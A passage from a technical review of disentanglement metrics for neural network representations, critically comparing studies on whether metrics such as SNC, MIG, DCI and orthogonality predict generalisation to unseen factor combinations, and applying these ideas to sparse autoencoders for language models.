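| β-VAE | 33.0 | 67.7 | 14.8 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| β-TCVAE | 29.4 | 77.5 | 17.7 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| FactorVAE | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 89.5 | 95.7 |
| PartedVAE, no labels | 0 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 93.5 | 95.9 |
| PartedVAE, some labels | 0 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 76.7 | 94.2 |
| WeakDE | 0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
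| MTD | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

MTD trains with labels for every factor and gives each factor its own group of neurons. It performs perfectly on a random split of the images but fails almost completely on withheld combinations.

On the other two datasets, no model identified both factors in more than 2.4% of the withheld images. The β-VAE scored 0% on dSprites, although on random splits it got both factors right 98.7% of the time (without the adjustment for guessing). The paper's summary table lists 89.4% for the random splits, but that figure matches the average accuracy over all five factors.

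Low accuracy could also come from the classifier, even if the encoder is perfectly disentangled. The classifier takes every neuron as input, so it could learn that small squares never occur and rule out "square" whenever the size neuron indicates a small object. Mahon and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much. To check, they also tried a linear classifier, which they argue could not learn such a rule, and it was even worse at identifying both factors.

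For size alone, however, the linear classifier did better than the neural network in four of the six models on 3dshapes, excluding MTD. For PartedVAE without labels, the linear classifier reached 84.2% accuracy and the network 19.1%. The encoder therefore held information about the size of the unfamiliar objects that the network did not use. At least some of the low accuracies are due to the classifier as well as the encoder.

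### How strong are the correlations?

Mahon and colleagues then calculated how closely each metric's scores follow the models' accuracy at identifying both factors. They left out MTD, which gives six models on each of three datasets, or 18 points in total:

| Metric | 3dshapes (6 points) | All datasets (18 points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| C | 0.819 | 0.414 |
| MIG | 0.800 | 0.571 |
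| MED | 0.785 | 0.566 |
| Informativeness | 0.740 | 0.535 |
| SAP | 0.726 | 0.311 |
| DCI, combined | 0.717 | 0.493 |
| NK | 0.710 | 0.716 |
| IRS | 0.668 | 0.106 |
| D | 0.472 | 0.457 |

They do not report separate correlations for dSprites and MPI3D, because accuracy there is too close to zero to compare models.

SNC has the highest correlation in both columns, but its lead on 3dshapes is tiny and based on only six points. With so few points, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.12 to 0.98. The correlations of all the other metrics on 3dshapes lie inside that range, so we cannot rank the metrics from this column. The 3dshapes result does suggest that SNC has some positive relationship with accuracy.

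The main text gives p < 0.01 for both of SNC's correlations, but the calculation in the appendix gives 0.033 for 3dshapes. Either way, these p-values test only whether SNC's correlation differs from zero, not whether it is higher than MIG's.

The column for all datasets looks more decisive, but a metric can do well in it by giving higher scores on the easiest dataset, even if it cannot tell a good model from a bad one within a dataset. If the column's 18 points were independent, the interval for SNC's correlation would be 0.64 to 0.94, but they come from three datasets of very different difficulty. Accuracy is exactly 0 for ten of the points and below 3% for two more, and all twelve are from dSprites or MPI3D. A made-up metric that gave every model on 3dshapes a 1 and every other model a 0 would have a correlation of 0.85, the same as SNC, without measuring anything about the encoders.

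### Which factors count towards the score?

Mahon and colleagues also calculated SNC and NK in a way that gave these two metrics an advantage. For this comparison, they used only each metric's scores for shape and size, the two factors in the task, and multiplied them together. They averaged the other metrics over all the factors.

Mahon and colleagues checked whether the same restriction would help the older metrics. They could not apply it to D or IRS, which do not give a separate score for each factor. For the others, the results over all datasets were mixed:

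| Metric | All factors | Shape and size, multiplied | Shape and size, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.514 |
| SAP | 0.311 | 0.626 | 0.453 |
| C | 0.414 | 0.288 | 0.280 |
| Informativeness | 0.535 | −0.052 | 0.119 |

None of these comes near 0.850, so SNC keeps its lead when all the metrics use only shape and size.

The paper does not include the opposite check, in which SNC and NK also use all the factors. With the averages from the previous section, SNC's correlation across all datasets falls to 0.56, about the same as MIG's, and NK's falls to 0.32. Correcting the faulty SNC average for PartedVAE raises SNC's correlation only to 0.59. On 3dshapes, however, SNC's correlation rises slightly, to 0.90. SNC's large lead across all datasets therefore depends on knowing in advance which two factors the task will involve.

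### One model with a large influence

The result for 3dshapes relies heavily on PartedVAE with some labels, which has both the highest SNC and the highest accuracy. For the other five models, the correlations are 0.44 for SNC, 0.54 for NK, 0.66 for MIG and 0.69 for C. This reverses the order, but five points are too few to show that MIG and C are better predictors.

The accuracy for that model also appears to be wrong. It is 30.3% for both factors together but 0% for shape. There are four shapes, so an adjusted accuracy of 0% means the classifier got the shape right at most 25% of the time. It therefore got both factors right at most 25% of the time, which is 22.6% after adjustment. The figure for both factors is identical to the one for size, as it is for FactorVAE and WeakDE, so someone may have copied the wrong column. If the true value were 22.6%, the correlation on 3dshapes would be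 0.69 for SNC and 0.78 for both MIG and C.

The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that disentanglement scores tend to rise with performance. On 3dshapes, where the task is not impossibly hard, every metric correlates positively with accuracy. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Mahon and colleagues write that performance correlates "to varying degrees" with most metrics, and most strongly with their own.

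They expected NK to predict accuracy less well than SNC, because extra copies of a factor lower NK but don't necessarily make the factor harder to read. The XOR encoder is a counterexample, since its extra copy misleads the linear classifier.

### The disagreement with Montero and colleagues

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) had earlier found no link between disentanglement and performance on new combinations. They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3dshapes with some images withheld, then measured each model's error in reconstructing the withheld images. They scored disentanglement using DCI with a lasso.

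They distinguished three levels of difficulty:

- In the easiest, they withheld one narrow combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses in one corner within one range of angles.
- In the middle one, they withheld every image with a particular pair of values, such as all squares in the right half of the image. The models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- In the hardest, they withheld everything in the right half, so the models never saw those positions at all.

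The models succeeded only at the easiest level, and more disentangled models did no better than entangled ones. At the middle level, entangled models tended to fail by drawing a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a different shape that they had seen in that place during training.

Mahon and colleagues object that reconstruction depends on the decoder as well as the encoder. A reconstructed image may be poor because the decoder cannot generate an unfamiliar combination, even if the encoder represented it correctly. They also argue that pixel-by-pixel difference is a poor measure of image quality. They add that they tested more models, metrics and datasets.

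One of Montero and colleagues' own experiments supports the first objection. They removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. The decoder still could not generate images of the withheld combinations, so a failed reconstruction is not evidence of a faulty encoder.

But in a later study, *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) had already examined the encoders. They trained models to copy a single factor from one image into another, which produced highly disentangled representations, with DCI-based scores typically above 0.95. They withheld all dSprites images with a square in the right half, and similar combinations from 3dshapes and MPI3D, and examined the neuron values for the withheld images. On dSprites and 3dshapes, the encoder placed many of these images where it had placed familiar combinations. The errors on MPI3D were smaller.

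They also trained encoders directly on the true factor values, without a decoder. These encoders made the same kind of error, as did encoders retrained to work with a fixed decoder that had already learnt from the full dataset. MTD's results fit this pattern, since it too had labels for every factor and failed on new combinations.

The two groups therefore agree that encoders usually fail on new combinations of this kind. They disagree about whether a more disentangled encoder fails less often, and Mahon and colleagues' evidence that it does comes mainly from six models on 3dshapes. The encoders in the 2022 study count against any strong version of that claim. They scored almost perfectly on the combinations they had seen but still misplaced the others, and a metric computed only on seen combinations cannot detect those errors.

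### Which combinations are hard?

Montero and colleagues found one case where the disentangled encoders succeeded. When they withheld certain pairs of floor colour and wall colour on 3dshapes, the models placed the new combinations correctly and reconstructed them well. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a model can learn each colour from its own part of the image. Shape and position together determine the same pixels, so the model has to learn how they interact. Shape and size also interact this way, which may be why Mahon and colleagues' task is so difficult.

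The similarity between withheld and familiar images also matters. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets. They varied how many factor values a withheld image could share with the most similar training image, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. No model could handle values it had never seen, and nearly every model was perfect on familiar combinations. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with the number of shared values.

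Mahon and colleagues point out that an entangled model can pass an easy version of the test. Suppose a model mixes shape and size but keeps colour separate. If researchers withhold only small blue cubes, the model has still seen small cubes in other colours and can recognise them. It would fail if they withheld all small cubes. Mahon and colleagues avoid this weakness by withholding all images with a given shape and size.

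The question is still open. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation unclear, and cites several studies that found only limited evidence of a benefit.

### Is orthogonality a better predictor?

SNC requires each factor to have its own neuron, but many classifiers do not need this. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring whether different factors vary along perpendicular directions, even when those directions do not line up with neurons.

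The neurons v1 + v2 and v1 − v2 from the earlier example mix two independent factors equally, so D is 0. But raising v1 moves the representation along (1, 1), and raising v2 moves it along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so a rotation would give each factor its own neuron.

Their score is importance-weighted orthogonality, or IWO. To find the directions that matter for a factor, they project the representation onto fewer and fewer dimensions. At each step they drop the direction whose loss least harms a neural network's prediction of the factor. The increase in the network's error, as a share of the total, is that direction's importance α. Each factor ends up with a set of perpendicular directions b of length 1, and for factors j and k

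IWO = 1 − Σ √(α_j α_k) (b_j · b_k)²

where the sum runs over every pair of one direction from j and one from k. If each factor has a single direction, this is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between them. IWO is then 1 at 90 degrees, 0.75 at 60 degrees and 0 if the directions coincide. The rotated pair of neurons scores 1, and the encoder that holds both factors in one neuron scores 0. IWO can miss the second copy in the XOR encoder, however, because neurons 1 and 2 are perpendicular and already predict colour and shape perfectly.

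Geyer and colleagues scored 2,160 representations from six kinds of VAE on six datasets. They then measured how well three types of predictor could recover the factors from each representation. These are the correlations between each metric and the predictors' performance, averaged over the datasets:

| Predictor | D | C | MIG | IWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
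| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.44 |

The older metrics predict performance well only for the random forest, which splits the data on one neuron at a time and so benefits when each factor has its own neuron. Logistic regression and neural networks can combine neurons, and IWO is clearly the best of the four metrics at predicting their performance. The abstract's claim that the new metrics "consistently" show stronger correlations is too broad, because IWO is the worst of the four at predicting the random forest's performance.

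IWO's advantage may come partly from the fact that IWO, unlike D, already includes some information about how well a network can recover the factors, which is what the test measures. If a factor cannot be fully predicted, Geyer and colleagues spread the remaining error equally over all the directions, which lowers IWO. For example, in a ten-neuron representation that has lost one factor completely, IWO between that factor and a factor with a single direction is 0.68 instead of 1.

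Unlike Mahon and colleagues' task, the test also doesn't withhold any combinations, so the two studies don't contradict each other. SNC might predict performance better on new combinations and IWO on familiar ones, but neither study compares the two metrics.

### Orthogonality and new combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a reason to expect orthogonality to matter for new combinations too. They consider factors with two values each and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent. They require the classifier to be right about every combination after training on only some of them, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set it trained on.

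Under these conditions, they prove that the representation must be a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor. Changes to different factors must also move the representation in perpendicular directions. The proof covers training sets with just over half of all combinations, and much smaller sets of one combination plus those that differ from it in a single factor.

The coloured shapes with yellow circles withheld fit both descriptions. The perfect two-neuron encoder and a rotated version of it meet the conditions, but the XOR encoder does not. It represents a blue square as (0, 0, 0). Turning the square yellow adds (1, 0, 1), and turning it into a circle adds (0, 1, 1). A yellow circle should then be (1, 1, 2), but the encoder gives (1, 1, 0), which is why the linear classifier got it wrong.

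Uselis and colleagues also tested large pretrained image models, including CLIP, which learns from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They trained linear classifiers on 10% of the factor combinations in dSprites, MPI3D and a set of animal images, then tested them on unseen combinations. They also calculated the share of the variation in each model's representations that could be explained by adding together separate contributions from each factor. This share was between 0.4 and 0.6, so the models only partly had the required structure. On all three datasets, models with a higher share were more accurate on the unseen combinations.

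This evidence covers many more models than Mahon and colleagues' six, but the test is easier in one respect. Combinations were withheld only from the classifiers, and the encoders' training data may have included similar ones. The requirement of identical probabilities is also strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice.

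## When is it acceptable for several neurons to hold one factor?

A rotated encoder, in which every neuron mixes colour with shape, satisfies Uselis and colleagues' conditions. Weak disentanglement is closer to the one-to-one ideal, because each neuron holds only one factor, but several neurons may hold the same factor. Researchers disagree about whether a metric should penalise a representation for using several neurons for one factor.

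### The case for a single neuron

Mahon and colleagues defend strong disentanglement mainly because it is easier to interpret. If a factor can occupy any group of neurons, they argue, someone looking for it may have to check every group. Ten neurons form 1,023 possible groups, and each extra neuron roughly doubles the number. Even someone who knows what a group encodes may not know what one neuron in it does. Latent traversals also assume strong disentanglement, because they change one neuron at a time.

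The search is this hard only when no single neuron carries information about the factor, as with XOR. If two neurons each hold a copy of shape, the table of factors and neurons shows both after a single pass. The difficulty of the search is therefore a strong argument against factors that neurons hold only jointly, but a weak one against copies.

Mahon and colleagues add that it is unclear how to quantify weak disentanglement, but D and the modularity score come close to doing so, since neither penalises copies of a factor. The tests on withheld combinations do not show whether it is acceptable for several neurons to hold one factor, because models designed for either kind of disentanglement mostly failed them.

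### The case for a group

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* requires only that each neuron respond to a single factor, so several neurons may encode the same factor. One reason to allow this is that some factors have more than one dimension. For example, an animal's location on the floor of a room needs two coordinates, so at least two neurons have to encode it.

The other reason comes from the paper's theory of why neurons specialise. The theory assumes that activity cannot be negative and that the network keeps its average squared activity low. Suppose two independent factors each range from −a to a, and a neuron computes 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. Its lowest value is −1.4a, so it needs an added constant of 1.4a to keep its activity from going negative. A neuron that encodes one factor with the same variance needs a constant of only a. The constant adds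 1.96a² to the mixed neuron's average squared activity, but only a² to the specialised neuron's.

This saving favours neurons that each hold one factor, but it does not limit how many neurons can hold the same factor. A network could replace one neuron with four copies, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight. Each copy would contribute a quarter of the original output, and the total squared activity and total squared weight would stay the same.

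MIG would penalise the four copies, so the paper introduces the mutual information ratio, or MIR. If r is the average, over the active neurons, of the ratio described earlier (largest mutual information divided by the sum) and K is the number of factors, then

MIR = (r − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

The adjustment gives a score of 0 when each neuron is equally informative about all factors, and 1 when each neuron is informative about only one. In the earlier table, with entries of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for colour and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for shape, the three neurons' ratios are 0.9, 0.89 and 1. MIR is 0.86, which is between the D of 0.54 and the modularity of 0.99.

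*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* warns that MIR could misbehave on spiral-shaped relationships and that it looks low even for nearly perfect encoders. With six factors, for example, a neuron that carries 1 bit about its own factor and 0.02 bits about each of the others scores 0.89. MIR's denominator includes the information about all five other factors, whereas a gap between the two largest values would count only one of them. For the 3dshapes images, the paper reports MIG so that readers can compare its models with earlier ones.

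### An angle stored as a sine and a cosine

The earlier example of an object's direction gives a practical reason to use two neurons. A single neuron that distinguishes every direction must jump in value somewhere, because any continuous function from a circle to a single number gives the same value to at least one pair of opposite directions. Two neurons that encode the sine and cosine of the angle vary smoothly and together identify every direction.

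Suppose there are 40 equally spaced directions, as in dSprites, labelled 0 to 39. The sine takes only 21 different values, because most values belong to two directions. The table compares three ways to store the direction, assuming that no other neuron carries information about it:

| Score for direction | One neuron with the label | Sine and cosine | Sine only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG gap | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
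| Correlation used in MCC | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SNC | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| NK | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| D and MIR of the neurons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best accuracy from all the neurons | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |

The sine and cosine neurons each carry 4.37 of the 5.32 bits of information about direction, so MIG's gap is 0. SNC uses only one of the two neurons, so it can classify at most 21 of the 40 directions correctly, and it reaches 21 only if its bins separate all 21 of that neuron's values. NK is 0.49 because the other neuron is just as accurate by itself. D and MIR are perfect because neither neuron carries information about any other factor.

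The sine and cosine together fail the strong definition of disentanglement, which the first four scores use, but meet the weak one, which D and MIR use. The sine alone usually leaves two possible directions, yet no score above the last row is higher for the pair than for the sine alone. MIG even rises from 0 to 0.82 when the cosine is removed. A researcher who accepts weak disentanglement therefore still needs the accuracy from all the neurons to notice that removing the cosine loses information.

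The correlation also depends on which angle is labeled 0, which is an arbitrary choice. If 45 degrees were labeled 0 instead of 0 degrees, the better of the two neurons would have a correlation of 0.59 instead of 0.78, with no change to the encoder.

One practical drawback of the pair is that an engineer has to change both neurons together to turn the object. At 0 degrees the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1. A latent traversal that raises only the sine to 1 would reach (1, 1), which does not correspond to any direction, so the decoder may draw something meaningless. This supports Mahon and colleagues' point about traversals, even though the direction is easy to find and read.

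### Deriving a score from a definition

These disagreements arise partly because researchers often choose a formula first and work out afterwards what it rewards. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Yivan Zhang and Masashi Sugiyama, NeurIPS 2024) instead starts with a logical statement of the property and turns it into a number by replacing each "equals" with a distance and each "for all" with an operation such as a maximum or an average.

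Modularity, for example, requires that the neurons for direction have equal values in any two images with the same direction. To measure this, we fix the direction, vary everything else and compute how much the values of those neurons change. With a suitable distance, the result is 0 exactly when the requirement is met. The sine and cosine neurons meet it because their values do not change. The third neuron of the XOR encoder fails if we assign it to colour, because it also changes with shape.

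A rule that each factor may have only one neuron would be a separate statement with its own score. Researchers using the method must therefore choose explicitly between strong and weak disentanglement. The score also depends on which operation replaces "for all". A maximum penalises one bad image as heavily as many, while one bad image may have little effect on an average.

### Tolerance of damage

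Redundancy also protects a representation against damage. If one neuron holds all the information about a factor, as in strong disentanglement, losing that neuron means losing the factor. Mahon and colleagues concede this point, noting that tolerance of damage was one of the original arguments for distributed representations and that the brain tolerates damage well. They conclude that disentanglement "may not always be desirable" and that researchers should be clear about what they want from it.

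Using several neurons does not guarantee this benefit, however. Suppose each neuron fails independently with a probability of 5%:

| How the encoder stores the factor | Chance of losing it completely | Chance of losing part of it |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 5% | 0% |
| Two identical neurons | 0.25% | 0% |
| Sine and cosine | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| XOR of two neurons | 9.75% | 0% |

Storing a factor only as the XOR of two neurons nearly doubles the risk of losing it, compared with storing it in one neuron, because the failure of either neuron destroys the information. Storing it in two identical neurons reduces the risk by a factor of 20, and neither neuron mixes factors. Protecting a factor against damage therefore conflicts with compactness but not with modularity. The redundancy that Mahon and colleagues found in trained VAEs is less attractive, because they attribute much of it to entangled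 neurons.

They suggest using their two scores for different purposes. NK may matter more for interpretability, where one wants to know that a single neuron holds the factor, while SNC may matter more for performance on later tasks.

### What happens as neurons are added?

Joshi and colleagues propose that a metric's score should not change when an encoder gains neurons but recovers the factors equally well. To test metrics against this requirement, they built encoders for five independent factors and increased the number of neurons per factor, using 1,000 samples. MCC, D and R² all stayed stable only when the extra neurons were rescaled copies of single factors.

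Another of their encoders gives each factor a separate group of neurons. With two neurons per factor, one outputs a sine and the other a cosine. Larger groups divide the factor's range into intervals, and only the neuron for the interval containing the factor's value is active. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two neurons per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while D stayed near 1.

MCC falls because it uses only one neuron from each group, and each neuron covers a smaller part of the range as the group grows. Suppose a factor is spread evenly over its range and each of k neurons is 1 in its own interval and 0 elsewhere. The neurons at the two ends of the range correlate most strongly with the factor, at

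√(3(k − 1)) / k

This is 0.82 for three neurons, 0.69 for five and 0.52 for ten. A linear predictor that used all ten neurons could still explain 99% of the factor's variance. The values fall more steeply here than in Joshi and colleagues' comparison, so the exact values depend on how the factor varies and what the active neuron encodes. Their comparison also switches from a sine and cosine code to an interval code after the first step.

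D has the opposite problem. In another encoder, every neuron is a different linear mixture of the factors, so the encoder satisfies neither definition of disentanglement. Yet D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 neurons per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

Joshi and colleagues report this rise without deriving it, but chance alignment is a likely cause. If each neuron mixes five factors in a random direction, the neuron closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of 0.75 with it when there are eight neurons and 0.90 when there are 50. The factor's share of that neuron's variance grows from 57% to 81%. A predictor that relies on the best neuron for each factor therefore finds cleaner neurons as more are added, even though the encoder still mixes all the factors.

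The predictors for different factors are also less likely to choose the same neuron, as in Cao and colleagues' constructed encoder with 1,000 neurons.

For encoders with many neurons, MCC can penalise an arrangement that satisfies weak disentanglement, and D can reward one that violates it. Joshi and colleagues recommend using several metrics and comparing the results with those of an encoder that has as many neurons as factors.

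### Features in language models

The problem is especially relevant to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study language models. A language model turns text into long lists of neuron activations, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is trained to convert each list into a much longer one, in which most entries are zero, and to rebuild the original list from the nonzero entries. Researchers call each entry in the longer list a feature and hope it corresponds to one concept. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in assumptions and evaluation goals complicate conclusions about how well the method works.

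Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied disentanglement metrics to sparse autoencoders for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For each value, such as positive sentiment, they found the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They call the average of these correlations MCC, but they describe choosing the best feature for each concept separately, which would allow two concepts to share a feature, unlike one-to-one matching.

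D was high for all the sparse autoencoders, and simple classifiers could recover the concepts almost perfectly from the features. C was low, and when Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers on a limited number of features, accuracy generally stopped improving at about ten features per concept. By these measures, the autoencoders come close to weak but not strong disentanglement.

C and D are both hard to interpret at this size. C is normalized by the logarithm of the number of features, so in an autoencoder with 16,384 features, a concept that depended equally on ten of them would still have a C of 0.76. A low C suggests that the classifiers spread importance over many more than ten features. D was higher for the autoencoders than for the language models' original activations, but the autoencoders also have more features, and D can rise with size alone. An untrained autoencoder of the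 same size is a useful control, and Mueller and colleagues include one in their comparison of MCC scores.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether changing a feature that encodes one concept changes only that concept. They took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest activity in the training data, and passed the altered activations through the rest of the language model. A classifier on the model's final layer measured how much every concept changed. Given the high D, they expected each feature to affect mainly its own concept.

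They define selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all other concepts. These are the averages for autoencoders trained on data in which two concepts were only weakly correlated:

| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, which penalises total feature activity | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K, which keeps only the most active features | 0.84 | 0.45 |
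| Sparse shift, which trains on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine values of the other concepts, so a typical unintended change would be about half as large as the intended one, which is still far from independent control.

The features hardly interacted. When Mueller and colleagues changed two at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

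Both results would follow if the later layers responded roughly linearly. Suppose a feature is active only for the past tense. Raising it adds a fixed direction to the model's activations. If later layers compute sentiment partly from the activations along that direction, sentiment changes too, and the effects of raising several features add up. The feature would be perfectly modular for someone reading it but not for someone using it to control the model.

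The experiment may exaggerate the problem in ordinary use, because it sets features to five times their highest observed activity, far outside the normal range. It also changes one feature at a time, although a concept is typically spread over about ten. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with only four concepts. Still, the experiment shows that a high D can coexist with widespread side effects.

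### Does retraining produce the same features?

If a concept can occupy several features, two training runs may divide it differently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure whether repeated training produces the same features. They represent each feature by the direction it adds to the language model's activations, match the features from two runs one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, and average the absolute cosine similarities. This is a form of MCC that compares features with other features instead of with named concepts.

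For Top-K autoencoders with 16,384 features, trained on the language model Pythia-160M, the average similarity between runs was 0.80. Random directions in the model's 768 dimensions would match at only about 0.16. Rare features were less consistent, with an average of 0.51 for the rarest group compared with 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature and rate how similar the descriptions of matched features were. On a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar pairs averaged 8.3 and the least similar 1.7.

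Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If two autoencoders reconstruct the data perfectly from a fixed number of active features, and different sets of feature values never produce the same output, then with enough suitable data both must learn the same features, apart from order and scale. For 16 features with three active at a time, the theorem requires a special set of 940,800 examples. They used only 50,000 in a simulation of that size, and the Top-K autoencoder still matched the true features with a similarity of 0.97, so the theorem's conditions are evidently not necessary for consistency.

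In another simulation, the data had 80 true features and the autoencoder had room for 160. The learned features matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.95, but the features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several learned features can represent the same true feature about equally well, so each run may learn a different but valid set.

The comparison with the truth uses only the 80 best-matched features, while the comparison between runs uses all 160. If those 80 also matched at 0.95 between runs, the remaining 80 would average 0.59.

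One-to-one matching between runs therefore penalises surplus features even when each run is acceptable under the weak definition. It can also miss faults that the runs share. If every run learned the same features, and each feature mixed two concepts, the consistency score would still be perfect.
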